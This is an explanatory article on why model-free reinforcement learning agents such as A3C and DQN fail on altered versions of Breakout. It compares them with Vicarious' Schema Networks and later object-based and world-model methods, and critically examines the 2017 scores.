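# Why model-free Atari agents fail on Breakout with a raised paddle or an added wall

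## Breakout, model-free learning and tests without retraining

Breakout is a video game that Atari released in arcades in 1976 and for its Atari 2600 home console in 1978. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Since 2015, researchers have used it as a standard test of deep reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some programs trained this way outscore professional game testers by a wide margin. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious trained one on Breakout, then raised the paddle a few pixels or put a wall in mid-screen, and it scored far below a method they had built. Critics took this as proof that such programs acquire no concept of a paddle or a ball and only react to familiar patterns of pixels. But the program may have failed simply because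 it had practised on a game that never varied, and so had no occasion to learn what to do when the game changed.

### The game

Most AI research uses the Atari 2600 version of Breakout, in which the player has five balls and loses one each time it gets past the paddle. Under Atari's rules, a red or orange brick is worth 7 points, a yellow or green one 4, and an aqua or blue one 1. A second wall appears after the player clears the first, and clearing both gives the maximum score of 864 points.

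The player also uses the paddle to aim. In the arcade original, the ball leaves the paddle in one of four directions, depending on which part of the paddle it hits, according to Atari's technical manual. The ball's incoming angle makes no difference. A good player can therefore keep hitting one spot in the wall by choosing where on the paddle to meet the ball.

The reward for doing so is what the manual calls a "breakout", in which the player opens a gap in the bricks and sends the ball up through it. The ball then bounces between the back boundary and the rear rows, where the valuable bricks are, and scores repeatedly without touching the paddle until it comes back out. AI researchers usually call this tunnelling. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) gave it as an example of a surprisingly far-sighted strategy that a program from their company, DeepMind, had found using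 only the pixels, the controls and the score. Other researchers later rearranged the bricks to test whether trained programs really aim for tunnels.

### Learning from the score

DeepMind's program was DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), the algorithm that Vicarious later tested.

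Both treat a game as a series of time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and gets a reward $r_t$ and the next state. In Breakout the actions are to move left, move right, serve or do nothing, and the reward comes from the score. The state is a stack of the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single frame does not show velocity, so one screen would not be enough to tell a rising ball from a falling one.

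The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. Here the rule is a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. Training adjusts the network so as to increase the return, the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Both papers set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99. A brick broken 100 decisions from now therefore counts about 0.37 times as much as one broken immediately. The agent makes a decision every four frames and the game runs at 60 frames a second, so 100 decisions take less than seven seconds.

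Mnih and colleagues reduced every positive reward to 1 while training DQN, to put games with very different scoring on one scale. A red brick therefore earned the same reward as a blue one, and a tunnel could increase the agent's reward only by clearing more bricks or clearing them sooner.

A3C trains a network with two outputs: the policy, or actor, which gives the action probabilities, and the value, or critic, which gives $V(s)$, an estimate of the expected return from state $s$. In the 2016 experiments, 16 copies of the agent ran at once, each in its own copy of the game. Each agent fetches the latest shared weights, plays up to five actions, computes a weight update from the results, applies it to the shared weights without waiting for the other agents, and repeats. Because the agents are at different points in the game, the updates do not all come from a run of nearly identical screens.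 *Learning to Play* (2026) compares the stabilising effect to that of experience replay, the store of past moves from which DQN draws its training examples.

The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = \left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} \,\right] + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The sum in brackets is the reward received over the next $k$ steps, with $k$ at most 5, and the middle term is the critic's estimate of the reward after that. Together they estimate the return. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ gives the advantage, which is the amount by which this estimate exceeds the critic's earlier one. The policy's weights then move in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta)\,A(s_t,a_t)$, which makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

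Suppose the critic puts the current screen at 2.0 and the agent moves left. Over five steps the ball breaks one brick, on the third step, and the critic puts the screen at the end of them at 1.8. The return estimate is $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.99^5 \times 1.8$, or about 2.69. The advantage is +0.69, so moving left on such a screen becomes more likely, and a separate part of the update pulls the critic's 2.0 up towards 2.69. Had the ball broken nothing, with the same 1.8 at the end, the advantage would have been about −0.29 and moving left would have become less likely. (A further small term favours policies that keep their probabilities spread out, so that the agent does not settle too early on one way of playing.)

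Model-free learning works very well on ordinary Breakout. Mnih and colleagues reported average scores of 681.9 for A3C and 766.8 for a version with a memory component, compared with 303.9 for DQN. Each wall is worth 432 points, so both A3C agents cleared the whole first wall in most games.

### What "model-free" covers

A3C and DQN are model-free, meaning that they learn a policy or value estimates directly from reward and no part of either algorithm estimates how the environment responds to actions. The A3C update, for example, does not score the network on predicting the next screen. A model-based method learns or is given a model of how the environment responds, and uses it to plan. In Breakout, it might learn that a ball reverses direction when it hits a brick, simulate the ball's path for several possible paddle movements, and choose the movement with the best outcome.

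The term "model-free" describes how a network is trained, not what it contains afterward. If it helps to earn points, a network trained only on reward may still learn to encode the ball's position, its direction and even where it will land. It may also play without encoding any of these.

The DQN paper has some evidence on this, but it is ambiguous. Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's value estimate over a stretch of Breakout. It was near 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall, and passed 23 once it had, so the estimate rose before the agent scored the points. A network that represented the ball, the gap and the space behind the bricks would produce this curve, but so would one that had only learned that screens with a nearly open column are soon followed by many points. In Space Invaders, they found that the network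 gave similar internal representations to some screens that look quite different but have similar expected reward. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the network sorts screens purely by how alike they look, but only for screens from the game it was trained on.

### Shapes and positions in the network

DQN and A3C both process the screen with a convolutional network. People often expect such a network to cope with an object that has moved, and this is partly right, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter that responds to the end of a paddle responds wherever a paddle end appears, and its response shifts with the paddle. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, observe that one would therefore expect a filter's response to carry information about what is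 in the image but not where it is.

The later layers are different because a fully connected layer learns separate weights for each location and so can exploit absolute position, as Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) point out in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. The smaller of the networks in the A3C paper has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move 4 pixels at a time, then 32 filters of 4 by 4 that move 2 steps at a time, then a fully connected layer of 256 units. If the filters stay inside the image, the second set produces a 9 by 9 grid with 32 numbers in each cell, or 2,592 in all. Each of the 256 units has its own weight for each of those numbers, which makes about 664,000 weights, compared with some 12,000 in all the filters together.

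So the layers that select the action receive input from a raised paddle through different weights than from a paddle at its usual height. Because the paddle never changes height in ordinary Breakout, training adjusts the weights for cells further up the screen only in response to other things that pass there, mostly the ball. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so raising the paddle by 2 or 3 pixels produces a somewhat different set of responses, rather than the same pattern moved by one cell.

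Even the convolutional layers do not ignore position entirely. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter and no fully connected layer to tell whether an identical patch was in the top left or the bottom right of an image. It did so perfectly by using how filters behave at the image's edges. In larger networks the effect reached far from the edge, and ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, could still classify the patch's location 128 pixels in.

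None of this forces a trained network to depend on position. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) measured how much the outputs of image classifiers change when the input shifts, and found that the fully connected layers reduced this sensitivity even more than the convolutional layers. Those networks were trained on photographs, where the same kind of object appears in different places, which may be why their later layers learned to discount position. An agent trained on ordinary Breakout sees the ball in many places and the paddle move left and right, but the paddle is always at the same height.

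### Scoring on the training game and on a changed one

For years hardly anyone checked how a model-free Atari agent plays when the game changes. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate DQN network on each of 49 games for 50 million frames, then scored it on the same game. To limit the effects of chance and memorisation, they had each network play 30 times from different random starting conditions, with one action in twenty chosen at random. The A3C scores come from games in which the agent took over from positions that human players had reached. These precautions vary where play begins, but the paddle's height, the layout of the walls and the physics stay as they were in training. Breakout was also among the handful of games on which the DQN and A3C teams tuned their algorithms' settings.

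The software was part of the reason. Most of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator for Atari 2600 games. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) complained in *TOYBOX* that researchers can systematically alter very little about an individual game in this emulator. Vicarious had to write its own versions of Breakout.

A3C faced one task with real variety in the 2016 paper. In Labyrinth, a three-dimensional environment, every episode put the agent in a new random maze, where it collected apples worth 1 point and portals worth 10. It averaged around 50 points per one-minute episode, which Mnih and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned a reasonable general strategy for exploring unfamiliar mazes. The objects and rules were the same in every maze, so Labyrinth did not test how the agent handled altered rules. Still, the same algorithm coped with new layouts when the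 layout varied in training.

A zero-shot test runs a trained agent in a changed environment with no further training. It can distinguish between policies that earn the same score in the original environment. For example, one agent might move the paddle to where the ball will come down, while another has learned to link many particular screens to particular movements. Both might score 700 on the game they trained on. If the paddle is raised, the first should play about as well as before, while the second may fail.

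A low score on the changed game still has to be compared with something, because the change may have made the game harder for any player. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, therefore trained a second set of agents on the changed game from the start. In one experiment, they tested DQN agents trained on standard Breakout in a mode, built into the original cartridge, that hides the bricks until the ball hits them. These agents averaged 43.4 points. Agents trained on the hidden-brick mode itself averaged only 67.6, so much of the low score reflects how hard that mode is for DQN. The remaining gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because each group had only five runs and the scores of the agents trained on the mode had a standard deviation of 32.4.

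Even a large and reliable gap would not show why the agent fails. It may fail because it learned nothing more general than which movement to make for each screen, or because it learned something general about every feature except the one that stayed fixed throughout training. In ordinary Breakout the paddle's height never changes, so a policy that works only at that height loses no points until someone moves the paddle.

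## How a Schema Network learns and plans

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns rules about what happens next in the game and uses them to plan its moves as it plays. The agent, which Vicarious compared with A3C, has no policy network that could become tied to one paddle height. Like A3C, it trained without a raised paddle, yet it coped when the paddle moved. How it did so is relevant to whether training on an unchanging game is enough to explain A3C's failure.

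### Entities, attributes and schemas

A Schema Network receives an entity state instead of raw pixels. The entity state lists objects or object parts with their attributes and positions. All entities share the same set of attributes, each either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of an object was a separate entity. The 53 attributes were part labels, with 21 for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, and one each for walls and the ball. Each entity had exactly one active label.

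The network's knowledge consists of schemas. A schema predicts one attribute of one entity at the next time step, or a reward, from a set of preconditions. These can be attributes of the entity itself, attributes of its neighbours, and an action. The schema is active only if all of them hold:

$$\phi^k = \mathrm{AND}(\alpha_{i_1,j_1},\dots,\alpha_{i_H,j_H},a)$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is attribute $j$ of entity $i$, and the action $a$ is optional. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), written for a wider audience, gives the example of a schema that predicts the paddle will move left if the player presses left and the space to the paddle's left is empty. The agent learns each schema as a template that names no particular entity, then copies it for every place, time step and combination of entities it could apply to.

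Several schemas may predict the same outcome. A ball can change direction because of the paddle, a wall or a brick, and the network joins the schemas for these three causes with an OR. This keeps the causes separate, so the planner can pick one and try to bring it about.

Positions need an extra device, because an object that nothing moves should stay where it is. The network therefore has self-transitions:

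$$\Lambda_{i,j} = \mathrm{AND}(\neg\phi^1,\dots,\neg\phi^k,\alpha_{i,j})$$

Schemas $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^k$ would move entity $i$ from position $j$. If the entity is at $j$ now and none of these schemas is active, it stays there, which is called a self-transition. A position is active at the next step if any schema predicts it or its self-transition holds.

### Learning the schemas

The agent first turns its experience into a table $X$. Each row describes one entity at one time step and the cells within a fixed radius of it. If the radius covered only the eight adjacent cells, each row would have 477 entries, with 53 attributes for each of nine cells. For each attribute the agent tries to predict, a separate list $y$ records whether that attribute was active one step later.

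A binary matrix $W$ holds the schemas, one per column, with a 1 for each precondition. Its predictions are

$$f_W(X) = \overline{\overline{X}W}\,\vec{1}$$

where addition means OR and a bar means NOT. $\overline{X}$ marks what was absent from each row, so $\overline{X}W$ is 1 wherever a schema lacks at least one precondition. The outer bar turns this into a 1 wherever all the preconditions hold, and the vector of ones joins the schemas with OR. The agent looks for the $W$ that solves

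$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{D}\,|y - f_W(X)|_1 + C\,|W|_1$$

with $D$ the number of rows. The first term is the share of wrong predictions, the second counts preconditions, and $C$ sets the trade-off between them.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical except in very small environments, so Kansky and colleagues add schemas greedily:

1. Pick a case in which the outcome occurred but the existing schemas did not predict it.
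2. Use linear programming to find preconditions that all hold in that case, while every case without the outcome lacks at least one of them. Among the sets that qualify, the program chooses the one that comes closest to fitting the other cases in which the outcome occurred.
3. Run a second linear program that removes as many preconditions as possible without adding false alarms or losing any case that the schema already explains.
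4. Add the schema and return to the cases that remain unexplained, up to a preset number of schemas. (If the result contains fractions, a further step converts it to zeros and ones.)

Suppose the agent starts from a case in which the ball bounced off a paddle part while a wall happened to be on its left. A schema that required the wall would fit few other bounces, so the first program tends to leave that condition out. The second program removes any remaining condition that isn't needed to rule out false alarms. A condition that was true in every row of the table can't rule any out, so the program drops it. If the table had contained an entry for "the paddle is at its usual height", it would have been 1 throughout training, and the program would have dropped it from every schema. A3C's update has no explicit penalty for relying on unnecessary conditions.

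The procedure makes a strong assumption about the data. It accepts no false alarms, so it fails if the same situation leads to different outcomes. Kansky and colleagues removed such contradictions before learning began.

While it gathers experience, the agent plans with whatever schemas it has so far and occasionally takes a random action.

### Planning back from a reward

To plan, the agent lays out copies of its schemas over a window of future time steps. The result is a graph that links every attribute, action and reward in the window to its possible causes. The forward pass then works from the present towards the end of the window and marks everything that some sequence of actions might bring about. (The algorithm is max-product belief propagation, a standard method for finding the best joint setting of many linked variables.)

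This pass can mark a reward as reachable when it is not. If an object could move to A or to B, the pass marks both positions as reachable, and it may then do the same for a reward that requires the object to be in both places at once.

The planner backtracks from a reward to check whether it can be reached. It takes the earliest positive reward that appears reachable, assumes that it occurs, and searches for a schema that would produce it. It then searches for ways to satisfy that schema's preconditions, and repeats this until it gets back to the present. If it finds a contradiction, it tries another route, and if every route fails, it moves on to the next reward. Once it has a plan for a reward, it rules out as many negative rewards as it can. If no positive reward is reachable, it works back from the earliest predicted negative reward instead. The agent then carries out the actions and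 plans again.

### Why a raised paddle leaves the rule intact

In a simplified Breakout on a grid, a schema might have two preconditions: the ball is falling, and part of the paddle is in the cell directly below it. When both hold, the schema predicts that the ball will rise at the next step. The schema specifies the position of that part of the paddle relative to the ball and contains no row number.

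The ball is in column 10 at height 12, and each step takes it one cell down and one to the right. The paddle is three cells wide, is centred on column 13, and can move one cell per step. At its usual height of 2, it has to meet the ball at height 3, which the ball reaches after nine steps, in column 19. Any centre from column 18 to 20 will do, so the planner might move the paddle six cells to the right and wait for three steps.

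With the paddle raised to height 5, the ball reaches the cell above the paddle's row after six steps, in column 16, and the same schema applies there. The forward pass shows that the paddle's centre could be anywhere from column 7 to column 19 by then, so a bounce is possible, followed by a collision with a brick and a reward. Backtracking goes from the reward to the collision, then to the bounce, then to a paddle part in column 16 at step six. Three moves to the right achieve that, and self-transitions hold the paddle in place for the other three steps. An agent that had only learned to make six moves right on seeing this screen would have its paddle over columns 18 to 20 and would miss the ball.

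The same is true of a wall in mid-screen. If the agent has learned at the edges of the screen that the ball bounces off a piece of wall next to it, the rule applies to a wall anywhere, and the planner can look for shots that go around it.

Kansky and colleagues' table lists each entity's neighbours by their offset from it, and none of the 53 attributes is a screen coordinate. No schema could therefore depend on the paddle's height, whatever the training data contained. An agent must be able to tie its behaviour to the paddle's height, as A3C can through its fully connected layer, for an unvarying training game to make it fail when the paddle is raised.

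### What Vicarious supplied

The Schema Network did not learn to see. Kansky and colleagues assumed a vision system that detects and tracks entities, and in the Breakout experiments they gave the agent the part labels directly. Vicarious argued that extracting objects from Atari games is not a hard vision problem, which is plausible for flat coloured shapes on a plain background. Still, the labels told the agent that a paddle pixel was a paddle pixel at any height, which A3C had to work out from images unless it received the labels as well. (Vicarious also trained a version of A3C with this extra input.)

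Position attributes were also identified for the network in advance, and self-transitions applied only to those. The network had no information about what the other attributes meant, so it had to learn which preconditions mattered, which events earned points, and that the 21 labels for parts of a brick were irrelevant to prediction.

The games were deterministic and the entity states contained no errors. Vicarious said it imitated the deterministic Atari games because its learning algorithm handled them more easily.

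The assumptions were not specific to Breakout. Vicarious applied the method to its own version of Space Invaders after adding schemas for creating and deleting entities, a filter for unpredictable events and a simpler planner that only simulates forwards. When it raised the bunkers by 3%, the Schema Network's average score fell from 46.5 to 45.4 and A3C's from 44.2 to 34.5. With only two aliens, the Schema Network scored 10.7 and A3C 6.1, against 0.6 for random play. A version with a single alien was a weak test of A3C, because random play scored 7.5 there and A3C 6.9. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing blocks onto targets, a Schema Network trained on small layouts solved larger ones.

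### Later methods on altered games

The closest successor is the Delta Schema Network, which Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov tested on Breakout in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Its schemas predict only changes, with one set predicting which attributes will appear at the next step and the other predicting which will vanish. Like the original, it receives the object type of every pixel and works in an environment without randomness. After training with one ball, it achieved a similar average score with two balls without further training. Gorodetskiy and colleagues did not move the paddle or add a wall.

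Gorodetskiy and colleagues ran into two problems that the original design shares in principle. First, some learned schemas required an action that had coincided with the outcome in training but had no effect on it. A learner of explicit rules can therefore learn shortcuts too, and the researchers designed their planner to work around them. Second, the agent failed to clear all the bricks in some episodes because, once it had opened a path to the top wall, the next reward was too far off for the planner to find.

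*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea with language models. The system uses a language model to write many small programs, each describing one regularity of the game, then learns how much weight to give each one. As with Schema Networks, the objects come from a separate detector, which the researchers had to patch by hand for each game. They tested the system on Pong and on a variant with three balls and three opponents, where scores run from −21 to 21. It scored −12.3 on the original and −13.7 on the variant, so it played about as well on the variant but lost badly at both. PPO, a model-free algorithm, scored 17.0 and 1.3 after 20 million training steps. The program-based agent had at most 3,000 steps plus a short demonstration of ordinary Pong, so its advantage was that it needed less training, rather than that it ended up more skilled.

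*AXIOM* (2025) addresses the largest gap in the original work by learning to pick out objects from pixels. It groups pixels into objects by colour and position, sorts the objects into types, and learns how each type moves and what happens when two objects come close. On a Breakout-like game it collected an average reward of 189 over its first 10,000 steps, compared with 122 for BBF, a model-free method designed to learn from little data.

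The same study also altered its games, but halfway through training, so the agents could keep learning afterwards. *AXIOM* coped well when squares became circles and triangles. When the colours changed, it often treated the recoloured objects as new types, and its score dropped until it had relearned how they behave. In some games, making it ignore colour prevented the drop. BBF was unaffected by either change, possibly because it had not yet settled on a strategy. An object-based model can therefore also depend on a feature that never varied, if its designers let it use that feature to identify object types.

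### Whether a learned model is enough

Schema Networks differ from A3C in having a model and in the form of that model. Two 2026 studies of agents with neural network models help to separate these two differences.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts future observations from past ones and the agent's actions. Each agent cycles through playing the real game, updating its model and improving its policy on games the model simulates. Lu and colleagues froze each finished model, trained a policy from scratch entirely inside it, and tested that policy on the real game.

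| Agent | Original agent's score | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents played Pong very well, but no new policy trained in any of the models learned the game. In the simulated games, the ball vanished, reversed direction in mid-air or bounced wrongly off the paddle. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. For each of the four agents they tested more widely, the new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

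One proposed explanation is that the model only has to be accurate near the situations the current policy visits, because fresh data from the real game keeps correcting it. Freezing the models partway through training made some agents worse but not others, so this is at most part of the answer. Another proposed explanation is that the ball is too small to have much effect on training. Giving its pixels extra weight improved the results for four of the five models, though the best average was still only −1.0.

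Lu and colleagues did not alter the real game, so their results don't directly show how a model would handle a raised paddle. But a model that mispredicts the bounce in ordinary Pong is unlikely to predict it correctly after someone moves the paddle. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) likewise argue that neural world models tend to be tied to their training task, and propose making reward predictions depend only on a symbolic part of the model's state.

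Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested the role of relative positions more directly, though in a simple grid world rather than an Atari game. They trained two model-based methods, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room and measured how well the models predicted the result of a single move elsewhere. Some models received the agent's coordinates and direction. Others received its direction and the distances to the nearest obstacles in front, behind and on either side, and others received all of this. The measure was

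$$G_c = \log_{10}\!\left(E_c / \overline{E}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

where $E_c$ is the prediction error in the new setting and $\overline{E}_{\text{train}}$ the average error in the training room. A value of 1 means ten times the error.

In the best-controlled test, Mesbah and Wu kept the room's layout and rules but shifted its coordinates by 26 or 39 cells. Error grew with the shift for models that relied on coordinates but stayed much more stable for models with distances. Both kinds were neural networks trained in the same single room, so neither explicit rules nor varied training explains the difference. Mesbah and Wu point out that the distance inputs are an optimistic case, since they hardly change when the room moves. They measured prediction error, not how well an agent plays.

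The models that received both coordinates and distances performed better than those with only coordinates but worse than those with only distances. The distances were enough to predict each move, yet these models' predictions still got worse when the coordinates changed. In a single room, coordinates predict moves as reliably as distances do, so using them did not hurt the models' predictions during training.

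## The 2017 comparison of A3C and Schema Networks

Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on ordinary Breakout, then tested it on four altered versions of the game with no further training. With a raised paddle, the better of two A3C variants averaged 11.1 points, compared with 41.4 for the Schema Network. Each A3C figure in this comparison comes from only two trained agents, and Kansky and colleagues do not report those agents' scores on ordinary Breakout.

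### The altered games

In Vicarious' version of Breakout, the player gains points when the ball hits a brick and loses points when it gets past the paddle, according to *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the company's documentation for the released games. On the Atari cartridge, the player loses a life but no points for a missed ball. Scores in Vicarious' version can therefore be negative, and a score near zero may come from an agent that hits few bricks or from one that hits many but also misses many balls. Scores in the two versions are not comparable, including the hundreds of points that A3C gets on the Atari game.

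In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher than usual. In Middle Wall, a wall in the middle of the screen bounces the ball back, so the player has to aim around it. Random Target has one block of bricks, which vanishes when the ball hits it and reappears at a random position. Juggling has three balls and no bricks. The player can only lose points, so the best possible score is zero. The balls start in positions that let a perfect player keep all three in the air.

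The ball moves in much the same way in all of these games, but only Offset Paddle leaves the player's task unchanged, which is to get the paddle to where the ball will come down. Middle Wall and Random Target require careful aim. An agent gets little practice at aiming early in an ordinary game, because a full row of bricks runs across the top and almost any return hits something. Juggling requires the agent to choose which ball to go for, which it never has to do with one ball. An agent could know a good deal about paddles and balls and still do badly at these three variants, so failing at them is weaker evidence that it lacks this knowledge than failing at Offset Paddle.

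### What the agents received

Kansky and colleagues trained two versions of A3C. One received only the image, as three colour channels. The other also received 34 extra channels, each a grid the size of the screen. Four marked each pixel's object type, such as brick, ball or wall, and the other 30 each marked the position of a one-pixel part of the paddle. The researchers left out channels for the parts of other objects to save training time. They argued that this could only help A3C, because those parts do not affect how the ball moves or what scores points.

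The extra entity channels gave A3C much the same information as the Schema Network had, but in a different form. The Schema Network's data record only relative positions, while A3C's channels mark where each piece of the paddle is on the screen. Raising the paddle moves all 30 marks to rows where they never appeared in training. With these channels, A3C did not have to learn to recognise the paddle, but it still had to learn to ignore the paddle's height.

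A3C trained for 200,000 frames on the standard board. The Schema Network trained for 100,000 frames on a smaller board called Mini Breakout, so even its score on standard Breakout comes from a zero-shot test. Both differences should have favoured A3C, so they do not explain its low scores, but training both methods on the same board would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

### The scores

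Each figure in the table is an average score per episode, followed by what appears to be the standard deviation. The researchers stopped every episode after 2,500 frames.

| | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
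| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network scored slightly higher with the raised paddle than without it, so raising the paddle does not seem to make the game harder for a player that can adjust. The score may have risen because the ball has less distance to travel, which leaves time for more hits before the episode ends. This result partly makes up for a missing control. Kansky and colleagues did not train a second set of A3C agents on each altered game to see how well A3C could play it with practice, as Farebrother and colleagues later did with DQN. The 2017 paper also did not include random play in its Breakout table, so it is unclear whether an average of 0.60 is better than chance.

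The variation within A3C's scores is very wide. Kansky and colleagues state that the Schema Network beat the best A3C score by more than one standard deviation in every case. Taking the better A3C version for each game and its own standard deviation gives these gaps:

| | Gap in points | A3C's standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset Paddle | 30.32 | 17.44 | 1.74 |
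| Middle Wall | 25.67 | 17.44 | 1.47 |
| Random Target | 14.50 | 6.19 | 2.34 |
| Juggling | 17.41 | 17.39 | 1.00 |

The statement is correct, though in Juggling by only two hundredths of a point. It is also not a very informative test, because a standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary. The precision of an average also depends on the number of agents and episodes, and the paper does not give the number of episodes.

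The researchers trained A3C only five times and averaged the best two attempts, while the Schema Network's figures average all five of its attempts. This selection should raise A3C's average, so it cannot explain the gap. But it leaves two agents per figure, and the published figures don't show how much they differed. Suppose one image-only agent had scored about 20.7 in every Offset Paddle game and the other about −19.5. Their combined result would be almost exactly the published 0.60 ± 20.05, and the first agent would have coped fairly well with the raised paddle. Two agents that each scored about 20.7 in half their games and −19.5 in the other half would produce the same figures. Separate scores for the two agents would have distinguished these cases.

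The table may also contain copying errors. The deviation 17.44 appears both for A3C with entities on Offset Paddle and for image-only A3C on Middle Wall. On Random Target, image-only A3C and the Schema Network share a deviation of 5.02. These matches could be coincidences, and errors in the deviations would not change which method performed better.

### How well A3C had learned the original game

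The table's most serious omission is A3C's score on standard Breakout. Kansky and colleagues explain that A3C has no zero-shot score there because it trained on that game, but an ordinary score would have shown how much the agents lost when the game changed. If A3C with entities averaged 40 points on the standard game, it lost nearly three quarters of them with the raised paddle. If it averaged 15, it lost about a quarter, and most of the difference between its score and the Schema Network's already existed on the standard game.

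A3C could have been a mediocre player when the test began. Vicarious said on its website that the agent had reached expert scores on the original game, and showed a recording of it playing. But in a separate comparison of learning speed on Mini Breakout, Kansky and colleagues plotted the average of five Schema Networks against the best of five A3C agents, because A3C "did not converge as reliably". The 200,000 frames of training also amount to less than an hour of play at the Atari's 60 frames a second. Mnih and colleagues had given DQN 50 million frames per game, 250 times as many, though the two figures are not directly comparable because Vicarious' game may well be easier to learn than the Atari original.

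More training does not necessarily prevent this kind of failure. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), A3C agents that had passed 400 points on Breakout scored at most 3 on altered versions. The agents and alterations differed from those in the 2017 comparison, so these results cannot be used to fill in the missing score.

Vicarious' choice of a deterministic game also matters for A3C. When the same move on the same screen always has the same result, an agent can do well with a narrow routine, and as it settles into that routine it encounters fewer kinds of screen. A3C chooses its moves partly at random, which adds some variety, but randomness in the game itself would have added more. Other researchers had added such randomness to Atari games to defeat agents that memorise sequences of moves, but Vicarious considered this irrelevant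 to its tests because Schema Networks do not rely on memorisation.

### Whether the entity channels helped

The entity channels raised A3C's average on Offset Paddle from 0.60 to 11.10 and cut its losses in Juggling from 39.35 points to 17.52. They made almost no difference on Random Target, where the averages were 6.83 and 6.88, and the version with entities did slightly worse on Middle Wall.

In the paper, Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious conclude that such inputs can improve both training efficiency and generalization. About two months later, Vicarious called the improvement in generalization minor on its website. The scores partly support both descriptions. A gain of 10.5 points on Offset Paddle is not small compared with the Schema Network score of 41.42, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap. It could also be partly luck, since there were only two agents per version and the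 deviations were near 20.

The pattern is at least plausible, because the channels seemed to help in variants where the main difficulty is getting the paddle under a ball, and 30 of the 34 channels describe the paddle. Labels for paddle parts would help less when an agent has never learned to aim around a wall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also found limited benefits with other agents. Object-based inputs helped mainly when the game's appearance changed, and they did not fully remove shortcuts when its dynamics changed.

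### Bricks that cost points

Offset Paddle and Middle Wall change something that never varied in training. Kansky and colleagues ran one more experiment in which the important feature did vary. They trained both methods on a game where hitting a brick of any of six colours earned a point and hitting one of two other colours lost a point. The point-losing bricks made up about a third of the total and appeared in random positions. For the test, called Half Negative Bricks, they put all the point-earning bricks on one side of the screen and all the point-losing bricks on the other, and ended each episode after 1,000 frames. An agent that had learned which colours earn points should aim for the side with those colours.

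The Schema Network averaged 5.77 points. A3C averaged −3.80 with the image alone and 1.55 with the entity channels, and Kansky and colleagues reported that A3C had no preference for either side. This may be the paper's most important result for the training-variation explanation. If A3C fails only on features that stayed fixed during training, it should have learned about brick colour, which changed from place to place throughout training.

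The test may not settle this. If a third of the bricks subtract a point when hit and the rest add one, an agent that hits bricks indiscriminately still gains a third of a point per brick on average. It could do better only by aiming at particular bricks in a random mixture, which takes far more precision than choosing a side of the screen. So A3C could have earned a steady reward in training without learning to steer by colour. It may even have learned which colours add points but not how to aim at them. The scores are not enough to tell these possibilities apart, and because missed balls also subtract points, the scores don't cleanly measure which side the agent preferred. Counting hits on each side would have measured that more directly.

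The A3C figures also changed between versions of the paper. An anonymous draft that Kansky and colleagues submitted for review has the same scores for the four main variants, but different ones for this test:

| | Draft for review | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | 5.95 ± 5.53 | −3.80 ± 7.55 |
| A3C, image and entities | −1.75 ± 6.93 | 1.55 ± 6.41 |
| Schema Network | 6.34 ± 4.53 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

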